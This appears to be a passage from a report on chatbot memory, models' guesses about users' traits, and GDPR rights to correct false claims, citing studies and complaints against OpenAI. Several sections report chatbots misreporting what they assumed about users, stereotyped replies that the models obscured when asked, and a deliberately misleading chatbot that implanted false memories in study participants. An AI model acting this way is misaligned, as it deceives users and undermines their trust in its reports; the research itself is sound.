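Correcting one stored fact can also damage another that is true. Murshed rebuilt ERASE, a published method that rewrites stored facts when new ones arrive. It corrected the outdated fact, but with the smaller of two models it also changed a neighbouring one. Updating the nurse's employer, for example, might alter the correct entry about a partner who still works at Northfield.

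A system should check a correction as carefully as any other new fact. It can stop using the disputed entry at once but keep it stored until it has confirmed the change, so that it can restore the true entry if the user was joking or had mistyped. Before deleting an important entry, the chatbot should ask the user, for example, "Should I remove your penicillin allergy from memory?"

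## Guesses about the user, and when to state them, ask or stay silent

Users can correct only the claims they know about. A chatbot may guess a user's age, sex, income, health or religion without mentioning the guess, or it may state the guess as if the user had said it. Many of these guesses are right, but it is hard to decide which ones the chatbot should state, which it should ask about and which it should leave out.

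### How a model guesses

A language model learns from its training text which words and topics go with which kinds of people. Some clues are nearly conclusive. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

Most clues make a guess about the user more likely but don't confirm it. A question about pension rules suggests an older user, one about private school fees suggests a high income, and one about fasting hours suggests a religion. A question about metformin, a diabetes drug, suggests that the user has diabetes, but nurses, students and the children of diabetic parents ask about it too. The model can't tell these people apart unless the conversation contains other clues.

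A model's guess about the user can affect its replies even if the model never writes the guess down. As the model processes a conversation, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, which can carry information about who the user seems to be. Researchers read these numbers with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict a trait from them.

### The first accuracy figures

Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users, labelled the users' traits by hand and asked nine models to guess them. GPT-4 did best, with a first guess that was right 85.5% of the time and top three guesses that included the right answer 95.2% of the time. After a commercial tool removed places, ages, names and similar details, GPT-4 still got the location right in about 55% of cases, down from 86%. The researchers note that all eight traits they tested count as personal data under European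 law.

The researchers based the answer key on their own reading of the comments, which the users never confirmed, and scored only the traits they felt quite certain about. A user whose comments gave no clue to their income, for example, didn't count towards the income score. The 85.5% therefore measures how well GPT-4 picks up clues that a careful human reader also finds. Accuracy could be much lower for people who leave few clues.

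Results for the same trait also vary widely between tests. *PSG-Agent* (2025) gives figures for a system that fills in a user profile from chat history, shown here beside GPT-4's results on Reddit:

| Trait | GPT-4, Reddit comments | Profile system, chat history |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 98% | 41% |
| Relationship status | 92% | 71% |
| Location or region | 86% | 91% |
| Age | 78% | 93% |
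| Occupation | 72% | 99% |
| Education | 68% | 64% |
| Income or economic status | 63% | 37% |

The tests used different data and categories, so the gaps in accuracy don't only reflect differences in skill. But a developer can't assume that an accuracy figure from one kind of text holds for another.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, read a model's guesses about the user from its internal activations instead of asking for them. They had models role-play users of known age, gender, education and social status, then trained probes to identify these traits from the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, as it processed the conversations. On conversations held back from training, the best probes identified each trait correctly 94% to 98% of the time. The researchers then built TalkTuner, a dashboard that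 shows the guesses beside the chat and lets the user change them.

When 19 people used TalkTuner, its guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time after six turns. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70% for men and 59% for women. A dashboard that always showed "adult, female, college-educated" would have scored higher, at about 86%, because every participant had a degree and probably all were under 65.

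### Whom the guesses get wrong

A better test compares guesses with what real chatbot users report about themselves. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026), 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated their ChatGPT histories and stated their age group, gender and country. The researchers removed messages in which users described themselves in these terms, then had an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, guess all three from the rest. The model's F1 score was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often the guesses for a group are right with the share of the group's members the model finds.

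The errors followed stereotypes. The model tended to treat technical topics as a sign that the user was male, technical skill as a sign that they were Western, fluent English as a sign that they were American, and contemporary interests as a sign that they were young. It guessed that half of the women were men, and it got the country wrong for about half of the Pakistani users, often guessing the United States or Britain. It did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. In one conversation about code, it could get the gender, country and age of a fifty-year-old woman programmer in Lahore wrong.

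The evidence on health comes from invented users. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's first guess was right 77% of the time across 240 synthetic conversations. It was right 75% of the time for mental health traits, but only 40% of the time for how often a person gets emotional support.

Personality may be even harder to guess. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) compared guesses based on 46 people's web browsing with their own scores on five personality traits. A model's direct guesses did not correlate with the scores and had larger errors than giving everyone the published population averages. A method that combined several interpretations of each person did better.

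Yet ChatGPT readily describes its users' personalities. For *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (Seki and Tahara, 2026), 15 paying users in Japan asked GPT-5.2 to profile them. The Thinking version declined to guess gender for 40% of them and place of origin for 47%, but it never declined to guess personality or values. The users gave 72% of its guesses one of the top two marks on a six-point scale. The marks for personality may be too high, because people tend to recognise themselves in vague descriptions.

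### Profiles that grow

A longer history contains more clues about a user, but Zaman and Garimella found most of the gender and country signal in the first 5% of a user's history. Waiting for more messages may therefore do little to correct a wrong first guess.

More text also gives the model more to misread. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, had 18 regular ChatGPT users rate 215 guesses that a research tool had made from their chat histories. The users judged 77% accurate and 16% inaccurate. The tool based one wrong guess on a job description that a participant had pasted in, and in another it mistook a single request for a habit. These percentages may not hold for guesses in general, because participants chose half of the 215 for standing out and the tool chose the rest for being sensitive.

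ChatGPT's own memory contains similar material. Dash and colleagues found psychological insights about the user in 52% of the entries they studied.

Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, measured how much models add when they know very little about a person. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional people, typically a job and a hobby or two, and set tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's home. A judge model sorted 143,616 claims from the replies. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims went beyond the evidence. On average, 31% of all claims were inventions and 10.5% were stereotypes, such as saying that a software engineer lives in a modern, functional apartment.

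The tasks explain part of this, since nobody can describe a stranger's home without making things up. That task had the highest rate, 58%, and the gift task had the lowest, 27%. When the researchers asked the models only to list what they could infer, the judge rejected just 1% to 5% of the items. A chatbot might do better if it first listed what it could infer and then wrote its reply from that list, though the study didn't test this.

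In a small follow-up with two invented people, GPT-5.5 started with three stated facts and had inferred an average of 125 traits after eight rounds. It kept the trait "urban professional lifestyle" even after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The instructions told models to retain earlier traits, which made such growth more likely.

### Why an accurate guesser is often wrong about rare traits

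If 20 of 1,000 users (2%) have a certain illness, a model that guesses who has it and is right 90% of the time, both for people with the illness and for people without it, will flag 18 of the 20 who are ill and 98 of the 980 who are not. Only 18 of the 116 people it flags, about 16%, have the illness.

In general, the share of flagged users who have a trait is

$P(\text{trait} \mid \text{flag}) = \dfrac{s\,b}{s\,b + (1 - c)(1 - b)}$

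where $b$ is the share of all users who have the trait, $s$ is the share of those users whom the model flags, and $c$ is the share of the other users whom it correctly leaves alone. With $s$ and $c$ both at 90%, the result depends heavily on how common the trait is:

| Users who have the trait | Flagged users who have it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 2% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 1% |

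Overall accuracy is misleading here because, if 2% of users have the illness, a model that never flagged anyone would be right about 98% of users and would find none of the people who are ill. A model that found 90% of those people could wrongly flag only about one healthy user in 1,000 if 95% of its flags were to be right.

The starting share should come from users in a similar situation, not from the whole population. Diabetes is much more common among people who ask how to adjust an insulin dose than among users in general. But the developer must count the insulin question only once, either in the starting share or as new evidence. Counting it twice would make the guess look more reliable than it is.

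### A rule for stating or asking

With a realistic estimate of how reliable a guess is, a chatbot can weigh the risk of error against the trouble of asking. Let $p$ be the probability that the guess is right, $C_e$ the cost of an error and $C_q$ the cost of a question. The chatbot should state the guess outright only if

$(1 - p)\,C_e < C_q, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > 1 - \dfrac{C_q}{C_e}$

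If an error is 20 times as bad as asking a question, a guess must be more than 95% reliable to use without asking. For a guess that is 85% reliable, the expected harm from error is $0.15 \times 20 = 3$ times that of asking, so asking is better. The threshold falls to 80% if an error is 5 times as bad as a question, and rises to 99% if it is 100 times as bad.

A question is worth asking only if the answer could improve the reply enough to justify the interruption. If the user wants help with a spreadsheet formula, the chatbot has no reason to state a guess about their marital status, however confident, or to ask about it.

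### Setting the costs

A developer only needs to estimate how many times worse an error is than an unnecessary question, not how bad either is on its own. One way is to ask users how many unnecessary questions they would accept to avoid one error of a particular kind. For a job title in an application letter, 20 seems reasonable. For an allergy it could be hundreds, and for a favourite band perhaps two. The number should be higher if the user is unlikely to notice the mistake, if the system will store it or if other people will read it.

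Sensitive traits need a different approach. Asking "Are you depressed?" may upset a user almost as much as stating it would, so both asking and being wrong do more harm than with other traits. If asking did 10 units of harm and a wrong statement did 40, the rule would let the chatbot tell users they were depressed when it was only 76% sure.

A correct guess can be unwelcome too. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, participants rated 15 guesses as accurate but felt uncomfortable with them. Comfort was lowest, at 1.7 out of 5, for guesses that seemed both intrusive and surprising. For health, sexuality or religion, a better default is not to bring up the trait unless the user does, and to ask about the immediate need instead. For example, a chatbot can ask "Are there any foods you avoid?", which covers diabetes, religion and dislike without naming any of them.

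Wrong guesses are also more common for some groups of users than others. A guess about gender could be right for 95% of users and still be wrong for most women who write about programming, so developers should check the threshold separately for each group.

### Whether the model's confidence is good enough

A chatbot's own confidence isn't reliable enough to use as $p$. In the study by Seki and Tahara, GPT-5.2 rated its confidence in each guess from 1 to 6. These ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the users' accuracy ratings, where 1 would mean that both put the guesses in the same order. Encouragingly, the model was rarely very confident about guesses that users rated as wrong, but the study had only 15 participants.

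Sun and colleagues had models check their own replies for unsupported claims. Given one reply with many such claims and one with few, a model's self-check would rank them correctly 58% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance. Self-checks were misleading for comparing models. Qwen3-8B's self-check gave the lowest share of unsupported claims of any model, 13%, but the judge's rating gave it the highest, 49%. The overall pattern is uncertain because the study covered only 12 models.

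A model may rank its guesses well but still give unusable confidence scores. The rule needs *calibration*, which means that about 95 of every 100 guesses made with 95% confidence are right. Some confidence scores aren't designed to be calibrated. For example, a prompt in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) tells a model to score "clearly implied" traits between 0.6 and 0.89. Such a score describes the type of evidence and doesn't show how often such guesses are right.

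Developers can measure the success rate by comparing guesses with what consenting users report about themselves. If they check 59 guesses made at one confidence level and find no errors, they have good evidence that at least 95% of such guesses are right. A less reliable model would get 59 right in a row less than 5% of the time, since $0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$. Developers would have to repeat the check for each trait and each group.

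Until a developer has done this, the chatbot should state as fact only what the user has said. It should phrase its guesses as questions or leave them out, which it can do only if the system labelled them as guesses when it stored them.

### Ways to word a guess

Meta AI treated a researcher as a parent after she mentioned baby bottles. If such a user later asked for hotels for a weekend away, a chatbot could handle the guess in any of these ways:

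| Wording | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain assertion** | "As a new parent, you'll want a quiet hotel." | Presents the guess as a fact |
| **Hedge** | "You may have a baby with you, so I've chosen hotels with cots." | The guess still determines the answer |
| **Question** | "Will any children be coming?" | Interrupts the user |
| **Showing the source** | "You asked about baby bottles in May, so I've included hotels with cots." | A real source can still lead to a wrong conclusion |
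| **Silence** | A list of hotels, with no mention of children | The guess may have shaped the list |

Adding "may" to a guess about the user achieves little when the rest of the reply depends on that guess. A conditional such as "If you're bringing a baby, ask for a cot" works better because it makes no claim about the user and the answer is useful whether or not the guess is right.

A good question is about the task rather than the user. For someone planning a trip, "Will any children be coming?" is more useful than "Are you a parent?", because parents sometimes travel without their children and other people travel with a niece or nephew.

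Showing the source of a guess lets the user see where the reasoning went wrong. Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that linked each guess to the messages behind it. One participant wanted to be able to reply that the chatbot was wrong because "I only asked you one time". The study didn't test whether users catch more errors when they see the source, or compare hedges with questions, so the choice between these wordings is still largely a matter of judgement.

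### When silence hides the guess

A chatbot that says nothing about a guess may still use it. In Willison's dog picture, a harmless case, ChatGPT put the name of the user's town on a sign without making any claim about where he lived. More troublingly, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) found in *Stereotype or Personalization?* that chatbots gave racially stereotyped recommendations whether users stated their race or only hinted at it, and that the chatbots' answers obscured this when users asked.

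Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, showed how much a model's hidden guess about the user can differ from its stated answer. They simulated 14,000 conversations with three open models about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits. When the simulated user mentioned stereotypically Asian interests but no race, a probe classified the user as Asian in 99% of conversations with Google's Gemma 2, compared with 7% when the topics were neutral.

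When asked directly about the user's traits, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. But when a user with such interests asked for a story about a festival from their own culture, Llama 3.1 wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. A user who asks a chatbot what it has assumed about them may therefore get a reassuring but wrong answer.

Hidden guesses can also make a chatbot give false information about the world. When the TalkTuner researchers set their model's internal representation of the user to low social status, it claimed there were no direct flights to Hawaii, though it had offered some before the change. When one participant made the same adjustment, the model shortened a requested ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days.

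Stating a trait makes a chatbot less likely to get it wrong, but doesn't always prevent the error. In simulations by Neplenbroek and colleagues, when users stated their gender and then discussed interests stereotypical of another, probes of Llama's internal state found the wrong gender up to 39% of the time. The researchers could largely fix such errors by shifting the model's internal numbers towards the group the user had stated. When the user had stated nothing, shifting the numbers towards "no information" failed, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. This is a good reason to ask about a trait if it matters to the answer, because the user's reply tells the developer which group to shift the numbers towards.

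A chatbot can stay silent about a guess only when the guess makes no important difference to the answer. A developer can check this by sending the same request with the guessed trait set to different values and comparing the replies. A user can run a similar test in two unpersonalised chats, stating a different age or gender in each, but will need to repeat it several times to tell a real difference from chance. If the replies differ in ways that matter, the chatbot should ask the user or give an answer that covers both cases.

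### Can a false claim change what users remember?

Most people will reject a wrong guess about their job or their children. They may be less sure about what they read or said some time ago, and a wrong guess stated confidently could change what they remember.

Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, ran an experiment on this with 180 participants. Each participant read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the United Kingdom, then did a short unrelated task. The researchers then randomly divided the participants into five groups of 36. One group did nothing more, one read an honest summary of the article, one read a misleading summary, one discussed the article with an honest chatbot, and one discussed it with a misleading chatbot. Both chatbots were built on GPT-4o. The misleading summaries and chatbot mixed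 false details with true ones. Everyone then answered 15 questions about whether particular points had appeared in the article, and five of the questions were about the false details.

People who had talked to the misleading chatbot recalled the most false details and the fewest true ones, and were less confident in their correct memories than people in the honest groups. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the misleading summary had a smaller effect, too small to rule out chance. The conversation itself therefore seems to have made the false details more persuasive.

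None of this material concerned the participants' own lives. They had just read the article, had no stake in it and answered soon afterwards. The chatbot was also set up to mislead them. People would probably resist a false claim about their own marriage much better than a false detail about a Thai election. A false claim about what they told a chatbot eight months ago is closer to what the experiment tested, because it concerns a minor detail they may barely have noticed.

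The MIT Media Lab, where the researchers work, also describes an earlier experiment in which 200 people watched a video of a crime. Most of them then answered questions about it, including five misleading ones. Those who answered a generative chatbot's questions formed over three times as many false memories as a control group, and 1.7 times as many as people who filled in a survey. The number of false memories in the chatbot group had not fallen a week later.

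These false memories came from leading questions, so a chatbot can still mislead a user when it phrases a guess as a question. If it asks "Did you enjoy your trip to Lisbon?", a user with a hazy memory may accept that the trip took place. It can instead ask "Have you been to Lisbon?", which leaves the user free to say no.

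## Getting a false claim corrected under data protection law

If a user can't remove a false claim through a chatbot's settings, data protection law may require the company to remove it. In the European Union, this law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. It protects *personal data*, meaning any information that relates to an identifiable person, whether true or false. Most duties fall on the *controller*, the body that decides why and how to process the data. For a consumer chatbot, this is normally the company that runs it, and the privacy policy should name the legal entity. If an employer provides the chatbot, the employer may be the controller.

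The central right is *rectification*, the right under Article 16 to have one's inaccurate personal data corrected. A company can easily correct a sentence in a memory file, but correcting a false claim that a language model produces from its training is much harder. European authorities have not settled what the law requires in that case.

### When a claim counts as inaccurate

Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Controllers must take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay. This does not guarantee that nothing false will ever appear. Even Gawronski (2023), a lawyer who brought a case against OpenAI, accepts in *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data* that a controller need not search systematically for errors, as long as it acts when someone reports one.

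The same article ties accuracy to the purpose of the processing. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied this in a case brought by Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. In 2017 the Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were personal data, but that he couldn't use the right to rectification to change wrong answers into right ones. The script existed to show what he knew at the time of the exam, so his mistakes didn't make it inaccurate. He could have demanded a correction if, for example, someone had mixed up two candidates' scripts.

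By the same reasoning, a chat log is accurate if it reproduces what the user typed. A memory entry has a different purpose, because the system uses it to describe the user in later conversations. When the nurse jokes about being unemployed, the log of the joke is accurate, but a memory entry reading "is unemployed" is not.

*Deldits*, decided in 2025, concerned an Iranian refugee, a transgender man, whom Hungary had registered as female. The Court held that the accuracy of the entry depended on why the authority had collected it. If the purpose was to identify him, the register had to reflect the gender he lived in, not the one assigned at birth. Hungary could ask for reasonably necessary evidence but could not require proof of surgery.

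For chatbot users, *Deldits* means that an entry that was true when the system stored it can still be inaccurate for its present use. It also limits the proof a company can demand. A company might reasonably ask for a document before changing a billing name, but it rarely has good reason to ask for more than the user's word when an entry rests only on something the user once typed.

A company could argue under the purpose test that a chatbot exists to produce plausible text, so a false sentence is not inaccurate for that purpose. This argument is weak for the memory feature, since companies advertise it as a way for the chatbot to know its user.

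### A request, step by step

Suppose a chatbot still describes the nurse as a ward manager in September, and editing its memory hasn't helped. The nurse can take these steps:

1. Request a copy of the data under Article 15, including memory entries, summaries, guesses and their sources.
2. Ask for rectification under Article 16, or for erasure under Article 17.
3. Ask for restriction under Article 18, so that the company stops using the claim while it checks.
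4. Wait for the reply, which is due within one month.
5. Complain to a data protection authority under Article 77 if the company refuses, doesn't answer or fixes only part of the problem.
6. Claim compensation in court under Article 82 if the violation caused harm.

Getting a copy of the data before asking for erasure makes sense, because erasing a claim may also erase the record of where it came from. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that the copy must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction of all the person's data. A memory page that omits details, as OpenAI says its summary may, would not meet that standard.

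The company's first answer may be incomplete. In March 2023 Łukasz Olejnik, a security and privacy researcher, asked OpenAI for all the information it had about him. According to Gawronski, who represents him, the reply offered copies of his account details, billing information, IP address and chat history, but not of any personal data used to train the model. OpenAI said only that its data came from public sources such as the internet and third parties it had vetted. The correspondence continued until June. A request that lists exactly what the user wants to see is harder to answer with a standard document.

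The request for correction can be short:

> You have stored data that describes me as a ward manager. I held that post temporarily and left it in June. Please correct this under Article 16 GDPR wherever you store it, including in summaries. Please stop using it until you have done so, as Article 18 requires. Please also tell me who has received it.

A request is valid without article numbers, but citing them makes it harder for the company to treat the message as ordinary customer feedback. The last sentence relies on Article 19, which requires a controller to pass corrections on to anyone it has sent the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. This could matter if the chatbot has shared the claim with a connected service.

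A user who wants a false claim erased can cite Article 5(1)(d), which requires the company, as controller, to erase or rectify inaccurate data. Article 17 does not list inaccuracy as a ground for erasure, though it does list unlawful processing and withdrawn consent. To have the data restricted, the user only has to contest its accuracy. While the company checks, it may store the claim but may not use it without the user's consent, except for purposes such as legal proceedings. A chatbot company could comply by excluding the claim from retrieval. It must tell the user before it lifts the restriction.

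If the company receives the request on 14 September, it has until 14 October to answer. It can take up to two more months if the request is complex or one of many, but it must explain the delay by 14 October. A refusal is due by the same date and must give reasons and mention the right to complain. The company can ask for proof of identity only if it has reasonable doubts about who sent the request, so it helps to use the email address linked to the account.

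The user can complain to the authority in the country where they live or work, or where the violation took place. A useful complaint includes the conversation, the stored entry, the request and the reply. If the authority gives no update within three months, the user can take the authority to court. The user can also sue the company without waiting for the authority.

Some users will prefer to have an organisation complain for them, which Article 80 allows. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, published a decision that makes such complaints harder to dismiss. Belgium's authority had dismissed a complaint about a cookie banner because noyb, the group behind the Holmen complaint, had initiated it rather than the person it represented. The EDPB told the authority to examine the complaint on its merits. McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB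 Decision Opens Floodgates to Activist Driven Complaints* (2026), a law firm's note written for businesses, criticises the outcome but concludes that an authority must now prove abuse to reject such a complaint as abusive.

Compensation is harder to get. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that a violation alone is not enough, so the user must also show damage and a causal link. The damage need not reach a minimum level of seriousness, and distress can count. But if the nurse sent a cover letter with the wrong job title and lost an interview, the company could argue that the nurse had the chance to read it first.

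### From memory entries to model weights

What a user can realistically obtain depends on where the false claim is:

| Location of the claim | What to ask for | How well correction works |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory entry** | Rectification or erasure of every copy | Easy once the company has found the copies |
| **Inferred attribute** | Usually erasure | Easy to delete, but the company may dispute that it is inaccurate |
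| **One-off output** | Deletion of the saved answer and steps to prevent a repeat | Easy to delete, contested how much prevention the law requires |
| **Model's weights** | Removal of the claim or of the person's data | Technically unsolved, and disputed in law |

A memory entry is the clearest case for correction because it is readable text attached to one person's account, so a company can't argue that its model is too complex to correct. Article 16 also gives a right to have incomplete data completed, which fits an entry that lists someone as "ward manager" but leaves out "acting" and "until June". The practical difficulty is finding every copy of the entry.

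Inferred attributes are personal data too, since the Court in *Nowak* included opinions and assessments in the definition. But a company that has stored "may be interested in golf" could answer that the entry accurately records a guess. The user could then add a statement to the record under Article 16. If the company relies on its own *legitimate interest* as the legal basis for such guesses, the user can also object under Article 21, and the company must stop unless it shows compelling grounds.

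Users are often better off asking a company to erase a guess about them than to correct it. To correct a wrong guess about their religion, for example, they would have to tell the company what they believe, but they can have it erased without revealing anything new. The GDPR also forbids processing data about health, religion, sexuality and similar matters unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that this prohibition applies even if the information is wrong. A company therefore needs the same justification to store "User has diabetes" whether or not the user has it.

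A guess that the model never writes down is harder to reach, because an access request may turn up nothing.

When a false claim appears in a single answer, the user can delete the chat, but the bigger problem is usually that the chatbot may repeat the claim to them or to someone else. The company can block certain answers, have the model search the web before it describes a person, or train it further. The GDPR doesn't specify which of these measures is enough.

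A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes. No line in them contains a date of birth that an engineer could look up and change. Further training can make a particular answer less likely, but the model may still make the claim in response to another question. Researchers are working on *machine unlearning*, which aims to remove the influence of selected training data without retraining the whole model, but no method can yet guarantee that a claim is gone.

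noyb argues that only retraining the entire model would give a person certainty. Even that might not help with an invented claim. If ChatGPT improvised the murder story about Holmen because it had almost no data on him, then removing what little it had would not stop it from improvising again. Users in that position need the model to decline to answer or to check a source, more than they need anything erased.

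### Are a warning and a block enough?

Olejnik asked OpenAI to correct the title and date of a paper in a biography that ChatGPT had written about him. OpenAI replied in April 2023 that ChatGPT predicts the next likely word, that it warns users about errors, and that it was "unable to change the information". It offered to stop ChatGPT from generating his name. Critics have attacked OpenAI's position ever since.

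Seven months later, OpenAI gave Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, a somewhat different account. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) records OpenAI as saying it corrected inaccuracies where possible, for instance through further training, and removed the person's information from the output altogether where that wasn't enough. So OpenAI did not claim that correction was always impossible, but it treated blocking as an acceptable substitute.

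noyb objects to both halves of this approach. It argues that a company can't escape a legal duty by announcing that it doesn't meet it, so a line saying that ChatGPT can make mistakes changes nothing. It also argues that a block only hides the false data, which the company goes on processing internally. Gawronski adds that a block is neither rectification nor erasure. In his view it is a form of restriction, which Olejnik had never requested.

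The EDPB largely agrees with the critics about the warnings. In 2023 it set up a task force to coordinate the national investigations of ChatGPT. In its May 2024 report, the task force accepted that the purpose of training is not necessarily to provide accurate facts. But it said the accuracy principle still applies, because users are likely to take the answers as accurate, including answers about people. It concluded that telling users the text may be made up helps with transparency but does not satisfy the accuracy principle. These views were preliminary, and the task force did not find that OpenAI had broken the law.

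The objection to blocking is less clear-cut, because the law requires every reasonable step but not impossible ones. In April 2023 the Garante itself had ordered OpenAI to offer correction or, where that was technically impossible, erasure. The task force noted that OpenAI steered people towards erasure when it couldn't correct an answer. It did not prohibit this, but urged OpenAI to keep improving the ways people can exercise their rights.

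Blocking a chatbot from discussing someone helps some people more than others. Holmen, as a private person, would lose little if ChatGPT refused to discuss him. Olejnik publishes research under his name, so a block would be a poor substitute for correction because it would remove the correct information about his work along with the wrong title. A block would also be excessive for an error in a memory entry, where the company can just change the text.

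### Does a model contain personal data?

In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority published a discussion paper arguing that large language models do not store personal data. A model breaks text into fragments and stores mathematical relationships between them. On this view, the fragments and relationships carry no information about an individual, even if the model can later assemble them into a sentence about someone. It follows that people can't use their rights of access, rectification or erasure against the model itself.

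Hamburg's data protection authority accepted that users' rights apply to a chatbot's inputs and outputs. On this view, memory entries, profiles and answers remain covered, and only demands to change the model's weights would fail.

Critics of this view point out that models can reproduce some of their training text word for word, including names and contact details. They add that a file still contains personal data even if a program has to decode it first. Hamburg's authority replied that extracting such data often takes specialised attacks, and that occasional success doesn't prove that the model stores personal data in the legal sense.

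The EDPB took a middle position in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's authority. It said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that authorities should decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in its training data, or obtain such data through ordinary questions, even by accident. The company has to document why it thinks its model meets this standard.

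Many general chatbots would struggle to pass that test because they can recite facts about well-known people on request. The Opinion carries more weight than a discussion paper from one regional authority, though courts are free to disagree with it. It doesn't fully settle the Holmen problem, because its test concerns data about people in the training set, which wouldn't include a crime the model invented.

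### Three complaints without a published decision

Olejnik complained to Poland's data protection authority, UODO, in August 2023. His complaint asks UODO to order OpenAI to grant access to his data, correct it, and hand over its assessment of the risks to people's data. Besides the wrong title, ChatGPT had credited him with several articles he didn't write. It had also stated his gender, and when he asked the basis for this, it described an analysis of photos and biographical sources. The complaint treats that answer as evidence of how OpenAI processes data, though a chatbot's account of its own reasoning is unreliable.

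In *The technology has to be compliant with the GDPR* (2023), UODO confirmed that it was handling the case and predicted that the case would be difficult. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), by March 2026 Italy's was the only European authority to have published a final decision about the period of ChatGPT's launch. Olejnik's exchange with the chatbot dates from that period.

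In April 2024, noyb filed the second complaint in Austria on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. A date of birth is a cleaner test than a biography because it is either right or wrong, and the complainant can prove it with one document. OpenAI again answered that it could block the data on certain prompts but not correct it. The Cross-Border Data Forum mentions the case and reports no decision, but its review concentrated on the earlier launch period, so it is weaker evidence on whether there has been one.

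The Holmen complaint, which noyb filed in Norway in March 2025, relies on the accuracy principle alone. It asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the murder story and adjust the model so that it produces accurate results about Holmen. It also asks the authority to limit the processing of his data during the investigation and to consider a fine. To keep the case in Norway, noyb argued that OpenAI's Dublin office made no real decisions about the model, noting that a LinkedIn search found only 22 employees there, most of them in sales or customer support.

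That attempt appears to have failed. Under the GDPR's *one-stop shop*, a company with its main European base in one country deals mostly with that country's authority, the lead authority. noyb's case log records a June 2025 update from Ireland's Data Protection Commission as lead authority. In late November 2026, 20 months after filing, the log still listed the case as pending.

Olejnik had avoided Ireland for similar reasons. His *AI, LLMs, GDPR complaint, and human dignity* cites a French decision against Google, in which the French authority acted because Google's Irish entity had no power over the processing in question. A local authority can also keep a case that substantially affects people only in its own country, or take temporary measures if the matter is urgent. Even a false claim about one private person may fall outside the first exception, because the way a company runs its model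 affects users everywhere.

A complaint to a data protection authority may take a long time to resolve. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) describes a complaint about Meta from May 2018 that Ireland's authority had declined to investigate in full. An EU court ruled against the authority in January 2025, almost seven years later. A user with a false memory entry is therefore likely to get further by sending the company a precise request, or by bringing a claim in a local court, than by relying on the complaint alone.

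### What became of Italy's fine

Italy's data protection authority was the only one to reach a final decision on ChatGPT's launch. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, partly because ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people. It suspended the ban in April on conditions that included a tool for correcting or erasing data. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI 15 million euros.

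The Garante fined OpenAI 9 million euros for failings over the legal basis for training, transparency and age checks, 5.68 million for not running an information campaign it had ordered, and 320,000 for not reporting a data breach to it. None of the fine was for inaccuracy, although news of it may have given the impression that OpenAI had been punished for hallucinations. OpenAI had defended its accuracy by citing a study that found fewer hallucinations in ChatGPT than in rival services, but the Garante considered the problem far from solved. Because the problem was still continuing when the Irish regulator became the lead authority on 15 February 2024, the Garante sent it the part of the file on accuracy.

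On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision. It held that the Garante should have transferred the entire case to Ireland, including violations that had ended by February 2024. The court relied on a 2019 opinion of the EDPB, under which a pending case moves with the company's European base until an authority has made a final decision. The Garante had opened its case in January 2024, when it still had the power to do so, but did not decide it until November. The court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law.

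*Establish, Then Escape?*, a paper by legal scholars, argues that the court was wrong about jurisdiction and that the ruling leaves a gap in enforcement for the launch period. When the judgment came out, the Garante wanted to read the full reasons before deciding whether to appeal. Whatever happens to the fine, the accuracy question is now being handled in Ireland, as is the Holmen complaint.

The early Italian intervention led OpenAI, within weeks, to publish information about training and set up a form through which Europeans could object to the use of their data or ask for its deletion. On corrections, OpenAI told the Garante in April 2023 that it was still researching the problem and that people could email a dedicated address or use the same form.

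### Proposed changes to the GDPR

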